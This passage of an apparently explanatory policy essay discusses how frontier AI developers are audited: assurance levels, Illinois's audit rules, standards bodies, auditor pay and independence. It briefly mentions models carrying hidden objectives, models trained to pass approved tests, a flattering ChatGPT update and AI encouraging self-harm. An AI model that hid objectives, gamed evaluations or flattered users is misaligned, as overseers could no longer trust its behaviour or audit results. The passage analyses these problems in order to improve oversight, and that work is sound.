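The obstacles to the top two of the four levels are technical and organisational. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and trials to remove them. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would gain from more demand for audits. The co-authors do acknowledge, however, that neither of the top two levels can be reached yet.

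ISAE 3000's two levels measure only confidence in a stated claim. The AALs combine confidence with access and scope, and the three don't always rise together. An auditor with reliable server logs might give reasonable assurance that a monitoring system ran throughout March, without learning much else about the company. After a broad AAL-2 audit, the same auditor might be able to say only that they found no sign the company's safety claims were wrong. A customer would need to know the claim, the AAL and the strength of the conclusion.

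AAL-4, the top level, would rule out any deception large enough to matter, whereas financial auditors don't promise to find every fraud. But it would only rule out deception by the company, and an honest developer may not know that its model has a hidden objective.

An Illinois audit could fall at AAL-1 or AAL-2. It must cover internal controls across the company, which resembles AAL-2, but an auditor who mostly read the developer's documents would rely on the company much as an AAL-1 auditor does.

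Brundage and colleagues would also audit for a wider set of harms, including social effects such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and theft of models or data. Their audits would cover the flattering ChatGPT update, but an Illinois audit probably would not.

They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, while developers may update their models much more often. Annual audits may be enough for things that change slowly, such as who can veto a release. For the models themselves, Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring between reviews.

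### Who should write the standards

The Accord leaves this largely to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They know the technology better than anyone and could probably agree on standards quickly, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can pass.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a more formal version in July 2026. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. AI companies can't create either of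 those conditions themselves, and a developer could leave a purely voluntary body the first time it failed a test.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to regulate the auditors through a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. This would deal with Curran's neighbour and with competent firms that do careless work. But the body would need the auditors' records to inspect their work, and Illinois lets developers stop auditors from keeping copies.

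Manheim and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), worry more about too many standards than too few. They argue that writing standards piecemeal could do harm by producing inconsistent rules that people ignore. They want a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods as AI changes, and audits that cover the whole development process as well as the finished product. Their case for continual revision is persuasive, but it's less clear who would give one board authority over developers in several countries.

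The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance planned to start with a consortium that would develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance professionals, with certification to follow. This work could begin before there was agreement on how safe a model must be, but certification wouldn't settle whether an auditor should accept the 15-point result.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI supports it. An evaluator who is present during training might see a problem months before an annual auditor would, but may find it harder to criticise the company's staff after working beside them for a year. Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers, including Chinese ones, test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find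 faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

The American Institute of CPAs and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, already offer a package that combines two assessments, as Desai describes. One is a SOC 2 examination, an established type of report on a company's controls over matters such as data security. The other is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves technical testing, repeated every quarter. The combination makes sense, because a company could get a clean SOC 2 report without anyone having tried to trick its agent. But AIUC-1 covers agents that businesses buy and use, so a certificate for an insurer's customer service agent wouldn't show whether a frontier developer could contain its next model during training.

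Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments alone can't change companies' behaviour. She also wants standards of measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix problems and a clear allocation of responsibilities. Most of the proposals above include one or two of these. Developers have most reason to resist the duty to fix problems, since it could delay a launch.

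### Who pays the auditor

Under both Illinois's rules and the Accord, the developer chooses the auditor, and Illinois expressly lets the developer pay. Illinois forbids a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor that reports a failure could still lose next year's contract. An audit firm with three frontier developers as clients, each paying $5 million a year, would lose a third of that income if it reported a serious failure at one and lost the client. It would struggle to find a replacement because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

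Other work for the same client makes this worse. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. An AI audit firm could also earn more from advising a developer on safety than from auditing it. Illinois bars a "financial interest" between the two but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

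A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make a large difference. Factories there had been choosing and paying the firms that audited their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck the readings (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Rechecking would also be harder in audits of AI developers, because the adequacy of a safety framework is harder to remeasure than smoke.

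Illinois already has part of what it would need for a similar scheme, because the Act lets the state charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. Lawmakers could have the state collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. The main difficulty would be finding enough qualified firms, because with only two or three to choose from, random assignment would change little.

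Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for a lenient firm. Such shopping is a realistic worry because the Illinois Act does not explicitly stop a developer from dismissing an auditor over an unfavourable draft and hiring another. The developer must, however, publish the report it receives, unlike the New York employers that withheld their bias audits.

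### What readers will think an opinion means

Suppose an auditor concludes that a developer has substantially complied with Section 10, but a newspaper reports in 2029 that the developer "passed its independent safety audit". Many readers will think an expert has found the company's models safe.

This is the expectation gap that financial auditors have long faced. In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided it into three parts. The public may expect more than any auditor could reasonably do, the standards may require less than they reasonably should, or an auditor may do less than the standards require. The remedy for the first is better explanation, for the second better standards, and for the third discipline for the auditor.

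All three could apply to the 2029 audit. A reader may expect proof that no model has a hidden objective, which auditors can't yet deliver. It is reasonable to expect the auditor to judge whether a 15-point rise is acceptable, but Illinois doesn't clearly require this. If the auditor never looked at the trial, the work may have been poor. Without a settled standard, it would be difficult to tell poor work from a gap in the requirements. After an accident, the auditor could argue that no accepted rule required more work, and a court would have to decide what a careful auditor would have done, as the French courts did over the PIP breast implants.

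Clearer reports would help with the first part. The lead auditor could state on the first page that the report concerns compliance, name the models and controls it didn't cover, and give the level of assurance. Illinois requires the report to describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. But the developer can redact the report, and it writes or commissions the public summary, which it has little reason to open with the least favorable information.

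### Whether it is too soon for standards

Some methods that a standard might adopt today are weak, as the auditing games showed. If a standard written in 2027 listed approved tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and audit firms would have little reason to try anything else. A developer whose model later caused harm could also point out that the model had passed every required test.

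Waiting also has drawbacks. The Accord's companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, whatever standards exist by then. Without a standard, a cheap audit can carry the same name as a thorough one, and a firm that insists on deeper access may lose the contract to one that doesn't, which could also make weak methods normal.

The rules that depend least on AI research could come first. Auditors can be forbidden to assess their own designs, and required to keep records and disclose their other income from the client, before anyone finds a better way to detect hidden objectives. For test methods, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics and widen an audit when something looks wrong. This makes audits harder to game but also harder to compare.

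A standard could make audit methods easier to compare by requiring auditors to publish how well their methods have detected deliberately planted problems. An auditor could then switch to a better method without waiting for a committee to approve it, and clients would find it harder to present a weak method as a strong one. Someone independent would have to plant the problems and keep changing them, because an audit firm that chose its own test problems would soon learn how to find them.
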